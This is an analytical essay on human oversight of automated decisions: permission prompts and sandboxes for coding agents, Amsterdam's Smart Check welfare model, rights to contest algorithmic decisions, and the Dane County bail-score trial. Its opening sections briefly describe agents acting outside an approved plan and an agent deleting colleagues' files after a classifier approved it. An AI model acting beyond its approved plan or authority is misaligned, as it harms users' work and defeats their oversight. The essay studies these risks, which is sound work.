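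They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts, so the user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. This distinction is reasonable. Adaptation also may not be an improvement, since users can adapt by clicking "Always Allow."

Their remedies require more of developers and employers than of users. Developers should limit what an agent can do without approval, and group related actions so that people can review them together. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, stop rewarding sheer output, and plant known errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention.

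### Alternatives to asking every time

Showing fewer prompts is the obvious remedy, since constant prompting pushes people toward having no protection at all. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. How a system removes prompts also matters. The design in *Options, Not Clicks* limits "Always Allow" to a defined area, such as one folder, instead of applying it to everything a tool can do. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a user who approved the same request 20 times may only have been tired.

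Approving a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one that the user can understand. The user can see, for example, that the plan includes rebuilding a database when they only wanted a button moved. But they are approving what the agent says it will do, and it may act differently. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to the agent's later actions. Plan approval would be much safer if the software also blocked any action outside the plan.

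A restricted environment, or sandbox, limits which files and networks the agent can reach, so it protects users whether or not they are paying attention. But Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes often block legitimate work. The software then offers to run the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people turn the sandbox off. An agent can still delete anything inside the sandbox. Some practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they pay less attention to requests in a sandbox, which is sensible only if it contains nothing valuable.

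The other approach is to make actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It shows the user the changed files, which are easier to judge than a command. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

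Some harms can't be undone, such as a sent email or a stolen password, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. The user may also accept the final batch without reading it. Sandboxes and reversible actions still look like the best foundation, because they limit the harm when nobody is paying attention. Prompts could then cover the few actions that leave the sandbox or can't be undone. Michigan's promise to wait for appeals before collecting a debt follows the same principle.

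### Who answers when a classifier approves

If a user clicks "approve" just before an agent destroys his team's work, the agent's maker can cite the click to shift blame to him, much as the rent agency can cite the official's signature. Auto mode removes most of the clicks, so the maker should find it harder to use him as a moral crumple zone.

Suppose a programmer tells his agent to tidy up old work, the agent deletes files belonging to his colleagues, and the classifier allows it. He gave a vague instruction but never saw the command. The company built the agent and the classifier, made auto mode the default, and knew that the classifier sometimes interprets vague requests too broadly. His employer could have added a rule against such deletions or kept backups. If responsibility depends on control, the company should answer for the classifier's mistake and the employer for the missing backups.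 The programmer bears little responsibility, though he would bear more if he had deliberately turned off a safeguard.

The advice to review high-stakes changes personally could shift the blame back to the user. After a serious accident, anyone can see that the stakes were high, and the company can say that the user should have checked. It would be fairer to define high-stakes changes beforehand and have the software stop for review before making them. Mitchell and colleagues want developers, employers and users to share the work of oversight, but they do not say who should be liable when it fails.

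A classifier's approval also does not meet the legal requirement for human involvement in decisions about other people. If the rent agency let an agent refuse claims and had a second model check its decisions, the refusals would still be solely automated under Article 22, even if the second model had blocked many dangerous commands in tests.

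## Institutional oversight of the decision to use an algorithm

By the time a reviewer sees a score or a permission prompt, someone else has already chosen the software. Green wants the main check to come before that choice. He calls this institutional oversight, and he would require it when governments want to use algorithms for high-stakes decisions. An agency would have to do five things first:

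1. Check that the use does not cross a "red line", a prohibition that better accuracy would not lift. Some US jurisdictions have banned predictive policing in this way.
2. Judge how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.
3. Show that the people who work with the algorithm can do what the agency expects of them, and that decisions improve as a result.
4. Publish its reasoning and evidence.
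5. Get approval from the public or an elected body.

He calls an algorithm "trustworthy" if it has passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, and if outsiders can examine its code and training data. The tests are stricter when the stakes are higher. The lack of evidence about COMPAS's accuracy would have given Wisconsin a reason to refuse it.

In cities, the council would approve the use of an algorithm. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the notice-and-comment procedure that US agencies already follow for new regulations. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, and explains how its final rule responds to them. This is weaker than approval, because the agency still makes the decision. Courts often check whether the agency responded to the comments, but not whether the public agreed.

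### Who should decide what

For the second step, Green combines discretion and trustworthiness in a two-by-two table. The examples below are not his.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit. *Robodebt's debt calculations* | People decide without the algorithm. *Prison sentences in Wisconsin, with COMPAS* |
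| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mainly or entirely decides. *Checking whether a driver has paid to park* | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit. *Screening reports of child abuse, if the tool is well tested* |

Amsterdam's parking checks are a good candidate for mainly algorithmic decisions. A car with a scanner and an algorithm can check automatically whether drivers have paid (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Whether a driver has paid is a factual question, and a driver with a receipt can prove a mistake. Green thinks too much human involvement could make such decisions worse, so he accepts more automation than many laws on solely automated decisions allow.

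Robodebt exposes a weakness in the table, which covers only who should decide. Benefit rules leave little discretion over what someone owes, and the averaging method was unreliable, so the table would assign the decision to people. But officials who averaged incomes themselves would have been just as wrong.

People also disagree about how much discretion a decision needs. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the rules treat bail as a pure prediction problem, which Green considers suitable for algorithms, and the algorithm outperformed most of the judges. If it also passed the tests for trustworthiness, then according to the table it should make most bail decisions. Many critics would reply that jailing someone before trial needs individual judgment regardless of the local rules, or that nobody should use such scores at all. Accuracy tests cannot resolve that disagreement, which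 is a good reason to put the question to an elected body.

### What governments already require

Several of the existing policies Green surveyed required agencies or vendors to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness. Few banned any uses outright, and none required a test of how people and the algorithm performed together before use, or public approval of the decision to use an algorithm.

| Mechanism | What it requires | What it lacks |
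| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | The department assesses the risks and publishes the results before use | Approval by anyone accountable to the public |
| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | Public bodies assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | Proof that reviewers can catch errors, and public approval |
| Public algorithm registers | Agencies describe their systems | Any power to stop a system |
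| US surveillance ordinances | The city council approves the technology after public discussion | Proof that reviewers can catch errors, and coverage of tools other than surveillance |

Under the wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program, or another named senior official, must complete, approve and publish the algorithmic impact assessment. Making a senior official responsible for the decision to use an algorithm is better than leaving responsibility with whoever signs a refusal, but the official who approves the assessment may also want the program to go ahead.

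The federal guide on the directive's scope tells departments to test the measures they adopt to reduce risks, which could include a human reviewer, although the guide does not say so. The directive also covers pilots that affect real clients, so a department can't avoid an assessment by calling its system an experiment. But it excludes software that only automates calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria (Government of Canada). A department that repeated Robodebt's mistake might decide that averaging was just a calculation and never assess it. That would misread the exclusion, because averaging replaced an officer's judgment about the evidence. Outsiders might not find out about the error.

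Nobody has a reliable compliance rate for Canada. An early report, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, relayed the Globe and Mail's finding that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. By April 2024 there were 18, while the researcher Joanna Redden had counted 303 automated tools, 95% of them in federal agencies, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The government replied that many of the tools do not directly affect people or businesses. One, for example, tracks invasive plants. The government did not say how many of the other tools needed an assessment, so these figures do not give a compliance rate.

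A public register could help answer that question. Canada's first register covers more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). It includes systems still in development, so people can learn about some systems before they affect anyone. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa recommended linking each system to its impact assessment, which would make missing assessments easier to spot. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), who examined all 409 systems in the register, argue that registers themselves shape the boundaries of accountability. For instance, if a register doesn't record how often staff override a system, few outsiders will know to ask about it.

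Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to describe who a high-risk system affects, how it could harm them, and how people will oversee it. They will have to send the results to a regulator but will not need its permission to use the system. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one does not apply yet, so there is no record of compliance.

The surveillance ordinances come closest to the public approval that Green wants. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to publish a report on a surveillance technology's uses, impacts and governance. The city council then discusses the report at an open meeting and votes. Green describes this procedure but gives no figures on how often departments follow it or how often the council votes no. Software that scores rent claims would probably not count as surveillance technology, so its buyers could skip the vote.

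### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took many of these steps before it tried Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

Caseworkers normally choose which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped Smart Check would send fewer people to investigators and find errors in a larger share of their applications. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

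The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain, gave it 15 facts about each applicant, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city planned for one employee to check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another to investigate it, and a third to make the final decision. Staff would get training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

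The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, told it to stop. The council considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some of the variables the council had criticized, including age, and continued the project.

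### Two ways to count a wrong flag

The city tested an early version on recent applications. Staff then checked the ones it had flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
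| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

A non-Dutch applicant was about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Both were true because the model flagged far more non-Dutch applicants, and staff agreed with a larger share of those flags. If the true rate of problems differs between groups, reducing the gap on one measure widens it on another.

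Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of all applicants wrongly flagged in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice was reasonable but political, and the developers made it without a council vote. They retrained the model with different weights for Western and non-Western applicants, which almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between them. However, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for a disparity between those groups.

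### What happened in live use

Internal tests suggested that the retrained model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so in 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through it. The council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, described the council's role as "being informed" rather than voting.

The model flagged more applicants than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the ones who needed investigation (Pulitzer Center). The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the flagging threshold too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher threshold could have reduced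 the number of flags, but the new bias is harder to explain.

Openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, gives a more favorable account, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags. The reporters' version is better supported because they obtained counts of correct and wrongful flags from the city, while the platform gives none. But the reporters' accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, which would have been necessary to compare the two methods directly.

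All the accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, although the project's manager wanted about one more year to refine the model. The council agreed with Groot Wassink in April 2024.

A council vote before the pilot, as Green proposes, would have given the Participation Council's objections more weight. It might not have changed the result, because the evidence looked good then and the failure appeared only in live use. Green also proposes monitoring after adoption, but Amsterdam's experience supports a stricter rule under which approval lapses unless the live results meet standards set in advance.

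### Assessments as paperwork

An agency can cite an impact assessment, like an official's signature, as proof that someone has dealt with the problem. Robodebt's defenders cited the Ombudsman's 2017 report this way. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam on Smart Check, said the city had done "everything that the responsible-AI world recommends" but that the idea was still bad. IJmker also worried that the many protocols hid political questions, such as whether the city should profile applicants at all.

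Paperwork can mislead even after a project ends. The register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but still lists its expected advantages, including that it selects applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. The entry omits the pilot's results (Dutch Algorithm Register). Someone who read only this entry would think that Amsterdam had abandoned a fairer and more accurate system.

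But Smart Check also counts against the claim that assessments only ever legitimize. The city had said what the model must achieve, tested it on real applications, and stopped when it fell short. It is much harder for an agency to use an assessment to legitimize a flawed algorithm if it has to state beforehand which results would end the project. Groot Wassink also had to defend the outcome himself, and told the council that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. In Detroit, by contrast, the police chief could blame a bad investigation.

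### Public review that officials can ignore

The Participation Council had the most direct knowledge of how an investigation affects applicants, but it could only advise. The city treated its objection to the whole project as a list of faults to fix. Openresearch.amsterdam nevertheless concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in development. That is true of the variables, but the council had asked the city to stop, and the city ran the pilot a year later. The city discontinued the council in 2024.

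Giving such a group a veto could block useful algorithms as well as harmful ones. The project's manager doubted that the group would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal. If he was right, a veto would have blocked the model even if it would have spared people needless investigations. An elected council has a better claim to make the final decision, but it answers to all voters, most of whom do not receive welfare. It may prefer tougher fraud checks, or rely on figures from the department that wants the tool. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a misleading submission. Green acknowledges that meaningful public participation remains an open challenge.

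### The cost of waiting

Delaying an algorithm for review does harm if the existing decisions are bad and the algorithm would improve them. Suppose caseworkers send 1,000 applicants a year to investigators, 500 of them needlessly. If the software would prevent a fifth of the needless investigations, 100 people go through an unpleasant inquiry needlessly for each year of delay, but if it would add a fifth, the delay protects 100 people a year. Amsterdam's early tests suggested an improvement but its live pilot did not, so an agency should be wary of assuming that faster adoption would help before it has live results.

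An agency can shorten the wait by running the software in the background while caseworkers decide without seeing its scores. It can then compare the scores with the caseworkers' decisions on the same applications, and nobody faces an investigation because of an untested model. The comparison does not show how staff will respond to the scores once they see them, which needs a separate test.

Stopping Smart Check also had drawbacks. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times (Pulitzer Center). Green notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes. His procedure would work better if agencies also had to publish error rates for their existing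 process, because a council can't judge whether a tool is an improvement without knowing how well people do the job now.

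## Contestability for the people affected

A model that passes every test before an agency adopts it will still get some cases wrong, and the person refused is often the first to know. Contestability is that person's practical ability to find out about a decision, challenge it and get it reversed.

In a review inside the agency, an official works through a queue of files and sees only what they contain. When people can contest decisions themselves, the affected person starts the process and can supply facts the system lacks. The man who lost his job has only one decision to check, a strong reason to check it, and the letter from his former employer.

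An explanation alone does not enable a person to contest a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows what the decision was based on, but she can't verify the score, test whether different facts would have changed it, or produce evidence against it.

### What a working challenge needs

A challenge begins with notice. If the claimant doesn't know that software scored him, he may argue that the official misjudged him and never ask about the tax record behind the score. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model by Lyons and colleagues in which notice of the decision and notice of the right to challenge it are separate steps. The distinction is useful because an agency can easily send a refusal without telling the claimant how to object or by when.

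A person contesting a decision needs reasons specific enough to answer. A notice that mentions only a high risk score gives them nothing to dispute. If it states the monthly salary in the agency's records, they know to send a letter from their employer if that figure is wrong.

He also needs access to the data so he can check whether those reasons are true. Stewart examined 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. In the finished cases, challengers who got at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for those who got none.

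The large gap does not show that access helps challengers win, and Stewart warns of strong selection effects. The coding may also exaggerate the gap. Stewart coded all the cases alone and, in borderline ones, recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, so people with strong cases were more likely to be counted as having partial access.

Stewart proposes a right to rerun the software with different inputs. A claimant could replace last year's salary with zero and see whether the flag disappears, and the vendor would not have to reveal its code. Someone planning a false claim could use the same tests to learn which answers avoid a flag. Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests in high-risk areas, which might limit such misuse.

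The harm should also stop while the dispute lasts. An agency that wants to collect a debt can wait, as Michigan's unemployment agency has promised to do. The rent claimant is harder to protect because his claim is new and he has no existing payment to continue. The agency would have to pay him provisionally, and might never recover the money if his claim failed. For new claims, a quick decision on the appeal may be more realistic.

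Whoever hears the challenge needs authority to question the rule as well as the data. If the software treats two changes of address in a year as a sign of fraud, a claimant who really did move twice can't win by correcting his file. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that lenders can choose among many scoring rules, and that the same applicant may pass under one and fail under another. It argues that people have a right to be an exception to such a rule. An exception would help that applicant but leave the rule in place for everyone else.

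The last requirement is to correct similar cases. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. Other people benefit only if the agency then looks for those errors in their cases, which Australia's government did not do when tribunal members repeatedly rejected Robodebt's averaging.

### The case for a right to contest AI decisions

US proposals for regulating AI have focused on checking whole systems, for instance through audits and impact assessments. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that people also need an individual right to challenge decisions, including those made by private companies. It models this right on due process and presents it as an addition to system-wide checks. An audit might show, for example, that the rent software is right 95% of the time without identifying the man whose tax record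 is out of date.

Kaminski and Urban classify possible rights in two ways. A law can fix the details of a challenge in advance or leave them for someone to settle later. It can set only a procedure, or it can also give people grounds that entitle them to win. The table gives invented examples for the rent agency.

| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds for winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Details fixed in advance** | The claimant has 30 days to object and the agency has 30 days to answer | The same deadlines apply, and a refusal based on outdated income data is invalid |
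| **Details left open** | The claimant may contest a refusal | The claimant may contest an unfair refusal, and a later decision-maker works out what "unfair" means |

A right to an appeal procedure whose details are left open is the easiest for an agency to satisfy on paper, because the agency can design the appeal itself. Precise deadlines are easier to enforce, but an agency can meet every deadline and still reject good appeals. Claimants are best protected when the law sets both the deadlines and the grounds for appeal, but to write the grounds, lawmakers have to foresee the software's typical faults.

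A right to contest could also legitimize a flawed algorithm. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* lists greater legitimacy for the system as one benefit of contestation. If few people appeal, the right may give the public about as much false reassurance as a reviewer who approves every decision. Officials defended Robodebt partly by pointing out that recipients had a chance to correct the tax data.

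### Current rights in Europe and Britain

The right to contest in Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not cover automated decisions authorized by law, the exception that public agencies will usually rely on. The authorizing law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not list them. The GDPR's preamble says the safeguards should include a right to challenge the decision, but a preamble does not bind agencies as an article does. The rent claimant's right to contest may therefore depend on his country's benefits legislation.

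The SCHUFA ruling widened the range of decisions that count as automated. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the ruling did not settle how much people can learn about those decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case concerned a woman, called CK in the judgment, who wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her about her score suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the score properly. Dun & Bradstreet told CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

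The European judges held that CK is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be clear enough for her to contest the result, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not sufficient. Telling her how much different data would have changed the outcome may be enough. This resembles Stewart's proposal, except that the company chooses which changes to report. The GDPR separately entitles CK to see her personal data and check that it is correct.

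A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would expose a business secret.

The ruling gives people a strong right to reasons, but CK's case shows how hard that right is to enforce. Her dispute was about a €10 phone plan, and the European judgment came more than five years after she had won in Austria.

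Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also entitles people to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that an organization makes based on the system's output, so the organization can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. That would help people like the driver Uber interviewed, who lost his right to an explanation because a person had taken part in the decision. But Article 86 does not give anyone a right to contest the decision.

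It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed some duties along with the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act. A claimant could argue that he already has the right, and the agency could reply that no benefits software is legally high-risk yet.

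Britain's 2025 Act goes further than Article 22(3) in one respect, because its right to contest covers significant automated decisions whatever their legal basis. It also lets ministers add safeguards, specify how and when organizations must provide them, and list measures that do not qualify. So far, the provisions on automated decisions do not require an organization to suspend a disputed decision or correct similar ones. As under Article 22, the rights do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

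### Many errors and few appeals

The main objection to relying on appeals is that people already harmed by a decision have to do the work of getting it corrected. A man who has lost his job and is behind on his rent has to understand the letter, meet the deadline, find his documents and argue with the agency. People with the least time, money and confidence are probably the least likely to manage this, so the uncorrected errors may mostly affect them.

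A high success rate can hide these errors. Suppose the rent agency refuses 10,000 claims, 2,000 of them wrongly, and 5% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal.

| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Successful appeals | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 1,910 | – | 1,910 |

The agency can truthfully report that 75% of appeals succeed, which makes the appeal process look good, and that appeals overturn less than 1% of its refusals, which makes the software look good. But the process has corrected only 4.5% of the errors. Since 20% of the refusals were wrong, a critic who concluded from the 75% success rate that most of them were wrong would also be mistaken.

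The share of errors that appeals correct depends on two rates:

share corrected = share of wrongly refused people who appeal × their success rate = 5% × 90% = 4.5%

Even if every wrongly refused person who appealed won, the agency would correct only ten more refusals.

Michigan's review of its unemployment fraud findings is unusually good evidence that people who don't appeal may still be right. In its final review, the state's unemployment agency reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, so taking silence as agreement would have been wrong in most of these cases.

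People who appeal are rarely typical, as Idaho's reconsidered disability budgets showed, and success rates in court are even less representative. Challengers succeeded in 102 of the 120 finished cases in Stewart's collection (85%), but these were mostly disputes that a lawyer, regulator or advocacy group thought worth pursuing, and Stewart counted settlements as successes only if they reached $50,000. Someone disputing a few months' rent support therefore has no reason to expect the same odds.

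None of these figures gives the share of wrongly treated people who appeal. An agency needs to know that share to judge its appeal process, and could estimate it by rechecking a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

### Taking the burden off the claimant

One reply to the objection is that the agency should automatically review similar cases after a successful appeal. If 1,000 of the 1,910 remaining errors came from outdated tax records, a single appeal could lead the agency to all of them. That would correct about 11 times as many refusals as the 90 successful appeals did. But the agency would have to record why it reversed each decision. If the file notes only that the claimant sent a letter, staff won't know to search for other people with outdated tax records.

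Group claims can uncover faults that no single case reveals. An applicant rejected by hiring software can't tell whether it rejects most people her age. In a case that Stewart describes, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could compare results across applicants and found that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had screened out those over 55. The company settled for $365,000. An article on Verfassungsblog notes that courts are often a poor place for group claims because their remedies generally concern particular individuals. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* therefore calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Someone still has to organize the group, which is easier for a union of drivers than for tenants who have never met.

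Funded advocates could help people who would not appeal alone. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking each to imagine that an Amsterdam system for detecting illegal holiday rentals had flagged them. The participants wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers, and to get support from others in the same position. Welfare claimants probably need such help more, since they generally have fewer resources than people with a home to rent out.

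In the rent example, if advocates raised the appeal rate among wrongly refused claimants from 5% to 25% and the success rate stayed the same, 450 refusals would be corrected instead of 90, but 1,550 wrongful refusals would remain. Advocates might achieve more by spotting the outdated tax records in several clients' files and pressing the agency to recheck everyone affected.

The remaining reply is to shift the burden of proof. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* holds that the system's operator should have to show that a decision was fair and followed the rules. If this duty begins only when someone appeals, it makes appeals easier to win but doesn't help people who never appeal. Requiring the agency to have adequate evidence before it acts would protect them too. Under such a rule, Australia could not have demanded money based on averaged income, even from people who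 never answered its letters.

The rule should depend on the decision. An agency can reasonably ask a new claimant to show what he earns, because he has the documents and the agency may not. But if it refuses him because it suspects fraud, it should have evidence about his own claim, which a high risk score does not provide.

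## Testing whether reviewers improve outcomes

Contesting a decision puts the work on the person it harmed, so it matters whether reviewers prevent more mistakes than they make. An agency can work this out from three numbers: the software's error rate (e), the reviewers' catch rate (c) and their wrongful override rate (f). The errors that reviewers miss make up e(1 − c) of all decisions, and the correct outputs that they spoil make up (1 − e)f. So:

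final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate would be e, so review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 rent claims wrong. Officials with a catch rate of 40% correct 20 of the errors and leave 30. If they also wrongly change 3% of the 950 correct outputs, they add 28.5 errors on average, for a total of 58.5, which is more than the software makes alone. To break even, they would need a wrongful override rate of about 2.1% (20 ÷ 950).

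The break-even point depends heavily on how good the software is. With the same catch rate of 40%, it works out as follows:

| Software's error rate | Break-even wrongful override rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 17% |

An official who improves decisions today could therefore make them worse after the vendor fixes the software, even if she works exactly as before.

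The table also suggests that sending officials only the doubtful cases could help. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The software decides if the set has one answer, and a person picks if it has several. For some tasks this has made decisions more accurate. Suppose the rent software can pick out 100 doubtful claims that contain 30 of its 50 errors. Officials with the same two rates would correct 12 of these errors and add about two, so total errors would fall from 50 to about 40. But nobody would review the other 20 errors, and the method fails if the software assigns high confidence to wrong answers.

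### When one error is worse than another

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but a wrongful refusal can make a family lose its home, while a wrongful payment costs the agency some money. The officials in the example correct 20 errors and add 28.5. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the officials' effect depends on which kind of error they correct and which they add.

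| | Harm prevented | Harm added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They correct wrongful refusals and add wrongful payments | 20 × 3 = 60 | 28.5 × 1 = 28.5 |
| They correct wrongful payments and add wrongful refusals | 20 × 1 = 20 | 28.5 × 3 = 85.5 |

In the first row, review does more good than harm, even though it increases the number of errors. This holds as long as a wrongful refusal is at least 1.43 times as bad as a wrongful payment. In the second row, review is much worse than it looks from the error count alone. Experiments can't determine the weight of three, because it is a political judgment. An agency should set the weight before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could choose whichever weight makes its reviewers look useful.

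### Four ways to measure reviewers

A review requirement assumes that officials improve the software's decisions. To test that, an agency has to compare officials who see the score with the software alone. Researchers often compare officials who see the score with officials who don't, because software can't legally decide alone. That comparison shows only whether the software helps the officials.

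| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare people alone, software alone and both together on cases with known answers | Whether the combination beats either one | How officials behave under a real workload |
| Plant known errors among a reviewer's normal files | The catch rate under a real workload | The wrongful override rate, or whether real errors are as easy to spot |
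| Randomly assign real cases to different procedures | Whether a procedure changes decisions and their results | Which individual decisions were right |
| Monitor decisions after deployment | Whether results get worse over time | What would have happened without reviewers |

Planting errors is the easiest way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention, as Anthropic's study of dangerous commands showed. The agency also has to include files it knows the software got right, so that it can measure wrongful overrides. It needs a lot of files. If officials catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 54%. If they wrongly change 3% of 950 correct files, the true rate of wrongful changes could be from about 2% to 4%. An agency with those results still couldn't be sure that review was doing harm.

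If the law requires an official to decide every claim, the agency can still randomize how she reviews them. It could allow eight minutes for some claims and twenty for others, or require a written reason for half of them. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers in high-stakes work justify decisions in their own words. This sounds sensible, but it needs testing, because explanations of software outputs also sounded sensible before anyone tested them.

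All four designs need a way to tell right decisions from wrong ones. With rent claims, staff can recheck a random sample against payslips, as long as they don't see the original score or decision. Bail is harder because nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial score, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal record to rate two risks from 1 to 6, a missed court date and a new arrest. It also flags a high risk of violence. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the score for every eligible case but included it in the file only if the case number was even, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision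 Makers In Mind*.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The commissioners, who decide bail at a defendant's first hearing, moved modestly toward the recommendations. Of defendants rated 5 for new crime, they released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. New criminal activity did not differ measurably, following in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Violent offenses, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

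Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The score may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones very well, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have had little effect, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but behave if they had to pay it. If that is right, even a perfect score used by a perfect commissioner could not have reduced crime by much.

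Averages can also hide effects that differ between groups. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) summarizes an earlier analysis of the same trial, in which seeing the score made decisions more lenient for women but hardly changed them for men.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that county staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the trial's final report. The council that commissioned the trial had wanted a local test because such tools can have mixed and sometimes inequitable effects (Dane County CJC, 2024). The trial found no harm, so the early adoption probably did none, but the county could not have known that when it made the change.

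### Was the judge better than the score?

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so its main results do not show whether human review was worthwhile. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) partly answer this question using the same data. They count cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved when released without it, and release without bail as a mistake if the defendant then misbehaves.

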